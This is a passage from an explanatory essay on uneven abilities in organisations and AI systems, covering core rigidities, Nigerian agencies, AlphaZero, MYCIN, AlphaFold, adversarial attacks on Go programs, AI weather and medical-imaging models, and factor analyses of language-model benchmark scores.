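In 1992 Dorothy Leonard-Barton extended the argument from methods to whole organisations, using twenty development projects at five companies. She described a firm's core capability as a combination of employees' knowledge, technical equipment, management systems and values. Each of these can become what she called a core rigidity when a project needs something else. For example, a company famous for engineering attracts excellent engineers, promotes them and listens to them. Talented marketing people then prefer to work elsewhere, so the practices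 that strengthen the company's engineering also keep its marketing weak.

This is a stronger kind of unevenness than one caused by too little time to practise everything. If a firm's strength in one field actively discourages the people and methods it needs in another, firms that are better in one field could tend to be worse in the other. Neither Levitt and March nor Leonard-Barton measured whether this happens. Success in one field can also have the opposite effect, because it gives a firm money to hire people for another.

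### Strong and weak agencies in one government

Government agencies in the same country are useful to compare because they share a constitution, a treasury and a pool of recruits. Political scientists use the phrase "pockets of effectiveness" for agencies that work well in states where most do not.

Nigeria's food and drug agency, NAFDAC, is a well-known example. A. Irene Pogoson and Michael Roll described it in a 2014 book, edited by Roll, on effective agencies in developing countries. The agency had done little to stop a huge trade in counterfeit medicines before 2001, when the president appointed Dora Akunyili to run it. Akunyili, a pharmacologist whose sister had died after receiving fake insulin, dismissed corrupt staff, limited drug imports to two seaports and two airports, and publicised the names of offending companies. By the agency's own estimates, the share of medicines that were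 fake fell from about 41 percent in 2001 to 17 percent in 2006.

Over the same years, Nigeria's state electricity company was so unreliable that people joked that its initials, NEPA, stood for "Never Expect Power Always". Both bodies answered to the same federal government, so any general judgement of the Nigerian state would have been wrong about at least one of them. The agency's figures may overstate its performance, but few people would have thought it performed as badly as the electricity company.

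Akunyili had the easier job. She could achieve a lot with inspectors, a laboratory and publicity, while a reliable electricity supply needs power stations, gas pipelines and customers who pay their bills. She also had the president's support, which he could not give to every agency at once. Differences in the task and in political attention therefore explain some of the apparent difference in competence.

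The World Bank scores countries on government effectiveness, the rule of law and control of corruption, and countries that do well on one generally do well on the others, as people do on mental tests. The scores rely heavily on opinions, and an expert who admires a country's courts may rate its civil service too highly, but the tendency is probably at least partly real. Denmark has better courts and tax offices than Nigeria, but Nigeria's own agencies still differ greatly in quality.

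### The trouble with studying failures

Most case studies of organisations start from a known outcome. Scholars write about Polaroid because a famous company mishandled the shift to digital photography, and about NAFDAC, Nigeria's food and drug regulator, because it did unexpectedly well. This makes it easy to mistake a feature that many organisations share for a cause of success or failure.

Suppose 100 leading firms face a new product design, and 80 of them organise their engineers by component. If organisation has no effect and half of each group fails, 40 of the 50 failed firms will have organised by component. A researcher who studies only the failures may well blame that arrangement, even though 40 of the 50 survivors used it too.

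Henderson and Clark avoided part of this problem by covering a whole industry, including the winners. But they had developed the idea of architectural innovation from other industries, and they chose this one partly because it offered several examples. They also interviewed people in 1987 and 1988, when the winners were already known. Engineers looking back would naturally remember Kasper's report on the Canon machine as a blunder, and they have probably forgotten similar reports that turned out to be right.

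A better test would be to identify changes in product architecture before anyone knew their commercial results, and then follow every established firm. Some would surely adapt. Fujifilm depended on photographic film much as Kodak did, but it survived digital cameras by moving into medical equipment, materials for flat screens and cosmetics. The cases of failure are good evidence that a strong organisation can fail at a neighbouring task, and they offer a plausible explanation of how it happens, but they don't show how often.

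### Organisations as a model for AI

Writers on AI often compare companies with intelligent machines. The novelist Charles Stross has called corporations "slow AIs", mainly because they pursue goals that their employees may not share. Eliezer Yudkowsky's short essay *Corporations vs. superintelligences* compares the abilities of the two instead.

Yudkowsky argues that companies are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had entered a Go tournament in 2010, it could have done little better than to let its strongest player play. He also mentions the 1999 internet chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat players from the rest of the world, who chose their moves by vote.

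Kasparov's win over the crowd is weaker evidence than it looks. He needed 62 moves and four months, and the crowd's official advisers were four teenagers, all much weaker players than he was. The crowd may well have played better than any of its advisers would have alone. Discussion and shared analysis can apparently improve even a single line of thought, though here they did not improve it enough to beat the best player in the world.

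Nick Bostrom makes a similar distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller minds that vastly outperforms any present cognitive system across many very general domains. He expects such a system to do best at problems whose parts people can solve separately and check independently, and he does not think humanity has yet reached this level. On both accounts, what an organisation does well depends on which tasks can be divided. If a tenth of a job has to be done in sequence, even a million workers cannot finish it more than ten times as fast as one.

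A company like Kasper resembles a machine trained for one task. Long practice shaped both, and each holds knowledge in its structure that nobody has written down. The carmaker's engineers could not explain why their methods for designing bonnets worked, and the makers of a neural network often cannot explain why its settings work. What either learnt under old conditions can be useless or harmful under new ones.

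Companies differ from narrow AI systems in how they can change. A company that lacks a skill can hire someone who has it, buy another firm or pay a supplier. Polaroid, for example, went from chemistry to electronics in about ten years. A chess engine cannot add translation to its own abilities. Its developers could add it, but they would be the ones who noticed the gap and filled it, so the fair comparison is between a company and an engine together with the people who maintain it.

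Hiring helps only when someone knows what expertise is missing, and Kasper's managers had no reason to look for an expert in a problem they did not think they had. The same engineers could still have learnt to build a good proximity aligner, there or elsewhere, once somebody explained what mattered. Companies consist of people who can learn many kinds of work, so a company's failure at a new task is poor evidence that no intelligence is general.

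## AI systems built for one purpose

Narrow AI systems have the most uneven abilities of all, since some beat every human at one task and cannot attempt another. This unevenness comes from how developers build them, and AlphaZero is a good example because its design is simple.

### How AlphaZero learns a game

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how DeepMind's program AlphaZero learnt chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) without studying any human games. Its developers supplied the rules of each game as code that computes the exact position after any move and determines when the game is over and who has won. AlphaZero can therefore simulate millions of continuations without a real opponent.

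The program also has a neural network that takes a position and assigns each possible move a probability, a rough guess at which moves deserve attention. The network also estimates the outcome for the player to move, as a value between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win).

Before each move, a search uses the simulator and the network to explore possible continuations, 800 times per move during training. At each step it follows the move with the highest total of:

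average value so far + c × probability × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

The constant c sets how readily the search explores moves it has rarely tried. Suppose c is 1, the search has visited a position 16 times, and there are two legal moves. Move A has a probability of 0.7, 13 visits and an average value of 0.10, so its total is 0.10 + 0.7 × 4/14 = 0.30. Move B has a probability of 0.3, 3 visits and an average value of 0.05, so its total is 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.35. The search tries B next because B has had so few visits, even though A has the higher average value.

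AlphaZero begins with a random network and plays against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce this error in every position:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π × log p

Here z is the actual result (+1, 0 or −1) and v is the value the network predicted. For each move, π is its share of the search's visits and p is the probability the network gave it. The first term pulls the predictions towards the results, and the second pulls the probabilities towards the moves the search visited most. A better network improves the search, which then provides better targets for the network.

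| Game | Grids describing a position | Moves the network can output | Games of self-play | Training time | Result over 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 119 | 4,672 | 44 million | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | 362 | 11,259 | 24 million | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 17 | 362 | 21 million | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against AlphaGo Zero |

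The training times are short only because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games in parallel. One such chip would have needed more than five years for chess.

Critics objected that Stockfish had played under awkward conditions, with a fixed minute for every move. In a fairer match of 1,000 games, published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020, and the program has won most of the leading computer chess championships since.

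### A broad method and a narrow product

DeepMind trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game. The chess network's input is 119 grids of 8 by 8 squares, so it cannot accept a Go position. Small rule changes also call for new training. When DeepMind and the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik tested nine chess variants in 2020, including one without castling, they trained a new network for each.

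The learning method is much broader than any of these networks, because the same algorithm, with almost the same settings, worked for all three games. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that it is possible to be "general *and* strong". This is true of the method, but each trained copy is strong at one game and useless at the other two.

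AlphaZero's method needs exact rules, a clear result, players who can see the whole position, and enough computing power for millions of games. A salary negotiation has no exact rules or clear result, and neither side can see the whole position. MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, learnt its own model of how a game responds to moves, so its search did not need the rules. It matched AlphaZero at the board games and also did very well at Atari video games, but DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game.

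In AI systems built for one purpose, strength in one domain predicts little about strength in another, almost by design. The world's best chess network can't play Go because nobody built it to. This is weak evidence about intelligence in general, since the developers could have trained one network on several games.

### MYCIN and hand-written rules

MYCIN, a medical program developed at Stanford in the 1970s, was narrow for a different reason. People wrote its knowledge by hand as rules, each with a pattern and an action. The program asked a doctor about symptoms and laboratory results, carried out the action of any rule whose pattern matched the answers, and then recommended antibiotics. It covered only meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. On these it scored better than practising doctors and about as well as specialists, according to *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*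 (McCarthy, 1984).

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, nevertheless called programs of this kind "brittle". They were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually could not detect their own limits. If a doctor entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had entries for bacteria, tests and antibiotics but none for death, so its rules could not take death into account.

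McCarthy thought the form of the rules was part of the problem. Someone who knows that colliding objects make a noise can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to predict that a dog will hear an intruder step on gravel. MYCIN's rules encoded each fact only as a step in one procedure, so its developers had to write another rule for every new use.

MYCIN also had a more general method behind it, called EMYCIN, which other developers later used for a program about lung disease. But for each new field, people had to interview experts and write hundreds of rules, whereas AlphaZero's developers could start on a new game with little more than its rules and a lot of computing power.

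McCarthy considered common sense the key problem facing AI. General-purpose language models can now explain that a cholera patient needs fluids first, although they have strange lapses of their own. The lack of common sense was therefore a limit of hand-written rules, which other kinds of program have at least partly overcome.

### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding this shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, another DeepMind system, predicts it from the amino acid sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, the version that made the system famous.

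AlphaFold 2 also uses an alignment, a table that lines up the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If the amino acid at position 75 is unusually small whenever the one at position 20 is unusually large, the two positions are probably in contact, because two large amino acids would not fit together. According to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review article, one part of the network identifies such relationships and another moves the amino acids into place. The system then refines the result by feeding its output back in three times.

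AlphaFold's developers relied on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had determined over several decades and deposited in a public archive, since no simulator could check a guess about a new protein quickly and exactly. AlphaFold 2 won the 2020 round of CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that the organisers have not yet released. Its total score was 244.0, against 92.1 for the runner-up. DeepMind later published more than 200 million predictions, as *AI-Driven Deep Learning Techniques in Protein Structure Prediction* reports, and two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

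AlphaFold is narrow in that it only predicts protein structures, but it does so for an enormous range of proteins, and biologists have determined the structures of only a tiny share of them. Goldfeder and colleagues, who argue that AI should specialise, treat it as the prime example of a specialist. They distinguish between focusing a system on a domain and building knowledge of that domain into it. They expect developers to need less knowledge of proteins as computing power grows, but think a system will still do best if it concentrates on proteins.

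The dependence on alignments is a weakness. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* noted that the first AlphaFold's alignments were more useful for some proteins than for others. AlphaFold 2's accuracy also falls sharply when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences. Antibodies are difficult because the parts that bind to a target change quickly within a single body, so other species provide few clues. Some proteins switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold 2 usually predicts only one. It may also predict almost the same structure after a mutation that would make the real protein fall apart. Unlike MYCIN, it gives a confidence score for each part of its answer, and low scores often mark stretches with no fixed shape.

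AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs, but it sometimes predicts a neat spiral where the real protein is disordered. In February 2026 DeepMind's sister company Isomorphic Labs announced a successor for drug design, IsoDDE. The company acknowledged that such models must work on molecules unlike those in their training data, because so much of biology and chemistry is unexplored. It claims that IsoDDE is twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on such molecules, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim. Scientific American reported that the company was keeping the model private and that, even with its 27-page technical report, developers of open tools were unsure how to match it.

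### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

A narrow system can also fail badly at the task it was built for. KataGo, a Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it. This attacker repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

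The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and 72 percent when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. Expert human players learnt the method and used it without a computer's help against several Go programs.

Yet the attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs but loses to the attacker, so no single ranking of strength can predict all three results. Even within one game, skill against ordinary opponents does not guarantee skill against an unusual one.

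Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. KataGo's developer had already begun starting some training games from positions with dangerous rings, and the resulting networks defended well against the original attacker. But after further training, a new attacker won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and won 91 percent of its games against an earlier version that searched less.

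For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which the defender and the attacker took turns to improve. A new attacker then beat the final defender 81 percent of the time at 512 positions per move, using less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power. The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, but ring attacks still worked. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never face an opponent that exploits the weakness they share.

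The test was severe, since no human champion faces an opponent that has trained on a great many games against an exact copy of that champion. KataGo also remains superhuman in ordinary play. But people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo's networks did not learn a general defence even from many examples. The networks are much weaker in this kind of position than their results against professionals would suggest.

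### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Traditional weather models use the laws of physics, which apply to storms of every strength, to calculate how air and water move. AI weather models learn from past weather, so they may forecast a storm poorly if it is more violent than any in the record.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could forecast tropical storms stronger than those in its training data. They trained the model FourCastNet on the weather of 1979 to 2015, leaving out every sample with tropical air pressure below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, and this cutoff removed storms of roughly Category 3 and above. They then tested the model on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure falls below 970. Its forecasts barely went below 980, and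 when a forecast began with a storm already below 988, the model predicted that the storm would weaken.

The researchers also trained a version with the same amount of data missing but all the strong storms left in. It forecast the Category 5 storms fairly well, so the shortage of data did not cause the problem. The two versions did equally well on ordinary weather, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

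When strong storms were missing from the training data for only one ocean basin, the model could still predict Category 5 storms there with some success, evidently because it had learnt from similar storms elsewhere. Powerful storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure was just as low, probably because different physical processes drive them.

Later tests of newer models are more favourable. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI models with the physics-based forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. FGN, the best of the AI models, predicted the location of about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than those forecasts, but it still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. According to *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons*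 (2025), an earlier AI model, Pangu-Weather, beat physics-based models on storm tracks overall but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

Studies have reached conflicting results on whether AI models forecast record heat better than physics-based models. Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* in 2026 that physics-based models outperformed AI on record-breaking extremes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the opposite for heat over land, in every region and at every forecast length they considered. They used AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts, and argue that earlier studies compared single forecasts that estimated different quantities.

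The type of forecast a weather model makes can determine whether it shows the risk of a record temperature. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36 or 44 degrees, and the record high is 42. A model that minimises its average squared error will forecast 40, which gives no sign that a record is possible, whereas a probabilistic model can report a 50 percent chance of one.

These newer results are compatible with the experiment on missing storms, because the newer models had trained on the full historical record. A model can also forecast a local record by drawing on similar weather elsewhere, much as FourCastNet did with storms from another ocean. For example, a record temperature in London may be ordinary for a summer's day in Seville.

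### Incidental cues in medical images

Some medical image classifiers got good scores by using clues that had little to do with the disease they were meant to detect. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from the other. The networks could identify the institution almost perfectly, which helped them guess the diagnosis.

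Suppose each hospital supplies 1,000 images, with 340 cases of pneumonia at the first and 10 at the second. A program that labels every image from the first as pneumonia and every image from the second as healthy would find 340 of the 350 cases, or 97 percent, using only the source of each image. It would also wrongly flag 40 percent of the healthy people. Knowing the source would not help it detect pneumonia among images from a third hospital. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Zech's network scored 0.93 on new images from the original hospitals but only 0.82 on images from another one.

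Luke Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar problem in 2020 with a network that detected collapsed lungs. Many of the patients in the images already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. The network scored 0.94 on patients with a drain and 0.77 on those without, so it did worse on the patients who most needed a diagnosis.

Both networks are old, and developers now know to test on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. But training still favours any clue that reduces errors on the training examples, so a high score on similar images can exaggerate a system's skill at the medical task.

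### Specialists and general-purpose models in mathematics

In 2024 DeepMind tested two specialised systems on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. AlphaProof used a version of AlphaZero's learning method and wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them, while pupils have nine hours for the whole contest. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

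A year later, general-purpose language models from Google and OpenAI solved five of the six problems. Google's model, a version of Gemini Deep Think, scored 35 points, according to R&D World. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English within the contest's time limit.

Google had partly specialised the general-purpose model by giving it a selection of good solutions to learn from and including some general advice on Olympiad problems in its instructions. Specialised systems had also improved. Aristotle, a system from Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, also solved five of the six problems in 2025. General-purpose systems had caught up with specialised ones, but the result does not show that they had overtaken them.

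The two approaches also shared a weakness in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. Both of the problems that DeepMind's systems missed in 2024 were in this field, and so was the one that the language models missed in 2025. Very different systems found the same type of problem hard, so some of the unevenness may come from the problems themselves.

### Biology and chess

Small specialised models have done well in biology. According to R&D World's account of the 2026 AI Index, MSA Pairformer beat the previous leading methods on ProteinGym, a set of tests on the effects of protein mutations. It has 111 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. GPN-Star, a model for studying genomes with 200 million parameters, outperformed a model nearly 200 times larger.

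This is weaker evidence against general-purpose models than it appears. A model 200 times the size of GPN-Star would have about 40 billion parameters, the same as Evo 2, which was trained on DNA. If Evo 2 was the larger model in the comparison, both models were specialists. GPN-Star and MSA Pairformer both use alignments of related sequences, so their results may show that the right data can compensate for having far fewer parameters.

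Specialised chess programs have been far stronger than general-purpose language models. In August 2025 Kaggle held a chess tournament for such models, and OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual club player. The chess program Stockfish is rated above 3,600, although computer ratings are not strictly comparable with human ones. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 2,400 points below an opponent would score about one point in a million games. Language models have improved since then, but o3's successors needed to improve enormously to match Stockfish.

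In 2024 DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million chess games in which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the moves. Without any search, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. The type of network is therefore not the main obstacle to general-purpose models playing chess well, and they could presumably learn to play much better with enough training of this kind.

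### What decides which system does better

An exact simulator helps a specialist system most when more computing power is all it needs to get more practice, as in chess. The proof checker Lean offers something similar in mathematics by checking proofs automatically. But it does not supply interesting new problems or suggest which idea to try, and general-purpose models have learnt a lot about both from human writing. Protein folding has no such simulator, so AlphaFold depended on an archive of known structures that biologists had spent decades building.

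The form of the input also matters. An alignment of a thousand protein sequences is awkward to describe in prose, as is the state of the atmosphere at a million points. A network designed for such data can use patterns that a language model might never encounter. But Olympiad problems are already written in words, so people had to translate them into formal language for the specialised systems of 2024.

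| Task | Simulator or automatic check | Main training data | Natural form of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Exact simulator | Unlimited self-play | A board position |
| Protein structure | None that is fast and exact | Structures from laboratories | Aligned sequences |
| Weather | Physics models, which are approximate | Decades of past weather | Measurements on a grid |
| Olympiad mathematics | Proof checker | Human writing and machine-generated proofs | Words and symbols |

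Even when a general-purpose model is good enough, cost can determine whether a specialised system is worth building. Suppose a specialised system costs $1 million to build and a tenth of a cent per use, while an existing general-purpose model costs 5 cents per use. The specialised system saves 4.9 cents each time, so it recovers its building cost after about 20.4 million uses. A weather service or a chess website might reach that number, but a small laboratory with an unusual task would not. Running costs can differ by far more than the fiftyfold gap in this example. According to Sun and colleagues, AI weather models run at 10,000 to 100,000 times the speed of the best physics-based ones.

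General-purpose models have an advantage on tasks that share structure with other tasks. Training on algebra, programming and careful argument can all help with an Olympiad proof, whereas very little of what helps with a chess position helps with anything else. A general-purpose model that can run other programs does not need to learn chess to Stockfish's level, because it can pass the position to Stockfish and report the answer. The combined system has broad abilities and plays superb chess, although all of its chess skill comes from Stockfish.

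## Whether language models' abilities rise together

Unlike narrow systems, general-purpose language models can attempt almost any task set in words, so researchers can test the middle claim on them much as psychologists test it on people. Researchers have mostly found that models that do well on one benchmark (a standard set of test questions) also do well on others. The reason is much less clear.

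### From a table of scores to a factor

The analysis begins with a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The researcher rescales every column to the same average and spread, then looks for one or more factors that could explain the correlations between columns.

With a single factor, a benchmark's loading is its correlation with that factor. Squaring the loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance (a measure of how much the models' scores differ) that the factor accounts for, and averaging the squares gives the share for the whole table. For example, loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have squares of 0.81, 0.64 and 0.49, which average about 0.65, so the factor accounts for about 65 percent of the variance on those three benchmarks.

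Some researchers instead use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance. It does not separate the variance that benchmarks share from the variance specific to one, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with those from factor analysis. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis, in which they repeat the calculation on random numbers and keep only the factors larger than chance would usually produce.

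### From three factors to one

Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023). They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, according to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). The 2023 study's sample was small, and its three-factor model fitted the scores less well than social scientists usually require.

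In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and removed redundant ones, leaving 591. As Kearns describes it, they tried to sort the tests into the broad abilities of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, but no such grouping fitted. They found one general factor, plus a smaller one for reading, writing and specialist knowledge. The general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variance, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

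Other studies from 2024 had similar results. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that the first component accounted for about 80 percent of the variance among 77 models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) reported a figure of 75 percent across eight tests in Danish.

All those models are now obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75 percent of the variance, and every benchmark loaded on it above 0.76. In people, the share is typically 40 to 50 percent. But the models range from very weak to very strong, so a fairer comparison might be with a group that included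 both small children and adults.

### More basic tests

Haznitrama and colleagues suspected that the ten benchmarks missed more basic abilities, so they adapted three psychological tests and gave them to ten models. The models had to find the missing pattern in a three-by-three grid, search boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any needlessly, and sort cards by a rule that changed without warning.

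Models' average scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on standard benchmarks, so the general factor seems to extend to these tests. But scores on the picture version of the grid puzzles had almost no correlation with the benchmark average (0.09), though among the six models also scored on ARC-AGI-2, another set of visual puzzles, they correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI-2 scores. Models also did worse with pictures than with text. In the box search, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a written description to the picture.

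These results suggest that a factor found in mostly written tests may not predict visual reasoning well. However, ten models are too few to establish this, because an observed correlation of 0.09 in a sample that small is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Some scores were also erratic. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of an easy picture-based search, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Such noise weakens correlations even between tests of the same ability.

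### Bigger and newer models

Two abilities can appear closely linked only because developers have improved both over time. Suppose four invented models take tests of coding and geography:

| Model | Released | Coding | Geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2024 | 10 | 20 |
| E | 2024 | 20 | 10 |
| F | 2026 | 60 | 70 |
| G | 2026 | 70 | 60 |

The correlation between coding and geography ability is 0.92 across all four models, but −1 within each year, because the model that is better at coding is worse at geography. A buyer choosing between F and G would be wrong to assume that the one better at coding is also better at geography.

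Model size can have the same effect. Kearns studied 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks, including logic puzzles, sarcasm and questions about sport. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. He then subtracted the score predicted by each model's size on each task and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell to 0.48.

Model size therefore explains part of the pattern, but probably not most of it. It predicted scores on some tasks much better than on others, accounting for 52 percent of the differences between models on a task about humorous changes to names but only 12 percent on a puzzle about who is lying.

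Kearns's broader concern is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Two mathematics tests should correlate with each other more than with a history quiz. If the quiz predicts mathematics scores just as well as another mathematics test does, the scores are not evidence that a language model has mathematical ability in particular. He argues that the general factor in earlier studies was largely a proxy for model size. In his alternative statistical model, size influences several abilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fits the data better, even after allowing for its extra complexity, and the dominant factor disappears.

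This is a good reason not to treat the general factor as a discovery about how models think, but a weaker reason not to use one score to predict another. Large models are better at most tasks, and someone choosing between a large model and a small one can rely on that. Among models of similar size, the correlation between scores is weaker, so predicting one score from another is less reliable.

### Two tests that disagree

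In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) examined whether benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic tests do not. Developers now rarely publish the size of leading models, so Zhu used release date instead. The benchmark scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a public leaderboard, and were current as of 6 July 2026.

Four of the twelve benchmarks were economic in this sense. GDPval compares the quality of professional work, Terminal-Bench v2.1 sets tasks on a computer's command line, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test how well a model uses tools to serve a simulated customer. The other eight covered academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and following instructions. The leaderboard had enough scores for 421 model configurations (models at particular settings), but the main results come from the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

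Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component explained 79 percent of the total variance. Zhu also split the scores into three factors, and the first accounted for 74.5 percent of the variance that the three explained together. Release date explained about half of the variation between models on this factor. After Zhu removed the part of each score that could be predicted from release date, the first factor's share fell to 59.6 percent. This drop of 14.9 points is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33.

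Zhu then applied two tests to the economic benchmarks. The structural test showed that they did not form a factor of their own. The second factor in the original scores accounted for 0.91 benchmarks' worth of variance, below the threshold of 1.57 set using random numbers. After the date adjustment, again only one factor passed.

When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most strongly on the same one. This tentative factor was not purely economic, because two non-economic benchmarks, a set of hard command-line tasks and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers, loaded on it more strongly than the economic benchmarks τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking did.

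The predictive test held out one of the four economic benchmarks at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of those eleven accounted for 77 percent of the differences between models. Summarising them with three factors instead raised this to 81 percent and reduced the average squared error by about a sixth. The improvement was clear for three of the economic benchmarks but uncertain for τ²-Bench.

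These results are compatible because the structural test requires a second pattern large enough to stand out from chance in a sample of 96, whereas the predictive test can detect a much smaller pattern if it consistently improves the predictions. For example, a slight tendency for some models to do better at long tasks might help to predict GDPval without being large enough to count as a factor.

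The predictive gain also depended on the method. Two linear methods predicted better with three factors than with the average, but two methods based on decision trees predicted worse. The linear results are more credible because the tree methods fitted the economic benchmarks less well overall, but the gain is small enough that the disagreement is still a reason for caution.

The study does not show that economic benchmarks contain information that academic ones lack. When Zhu hid GDPval, the other three economic benchmarks remained among the predictors and could have produced the improvement. Three factors also improved predictions of the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average. Hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have better tested whether they are distinctive.

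For a company choosing a model, one overall score is a good first guide to how well it does on these benchmarks, but the separate scores are worth publishing because they contain information that the average leaves out. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, since a ranking that covers a longer period mostly reflects the models' age. Neither test shows how well a model would do an actual job.

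### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, goes further and reduces many benchmarks to a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, it draws on 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while one with a capability of 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

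Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. The units are arbitrary, so Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

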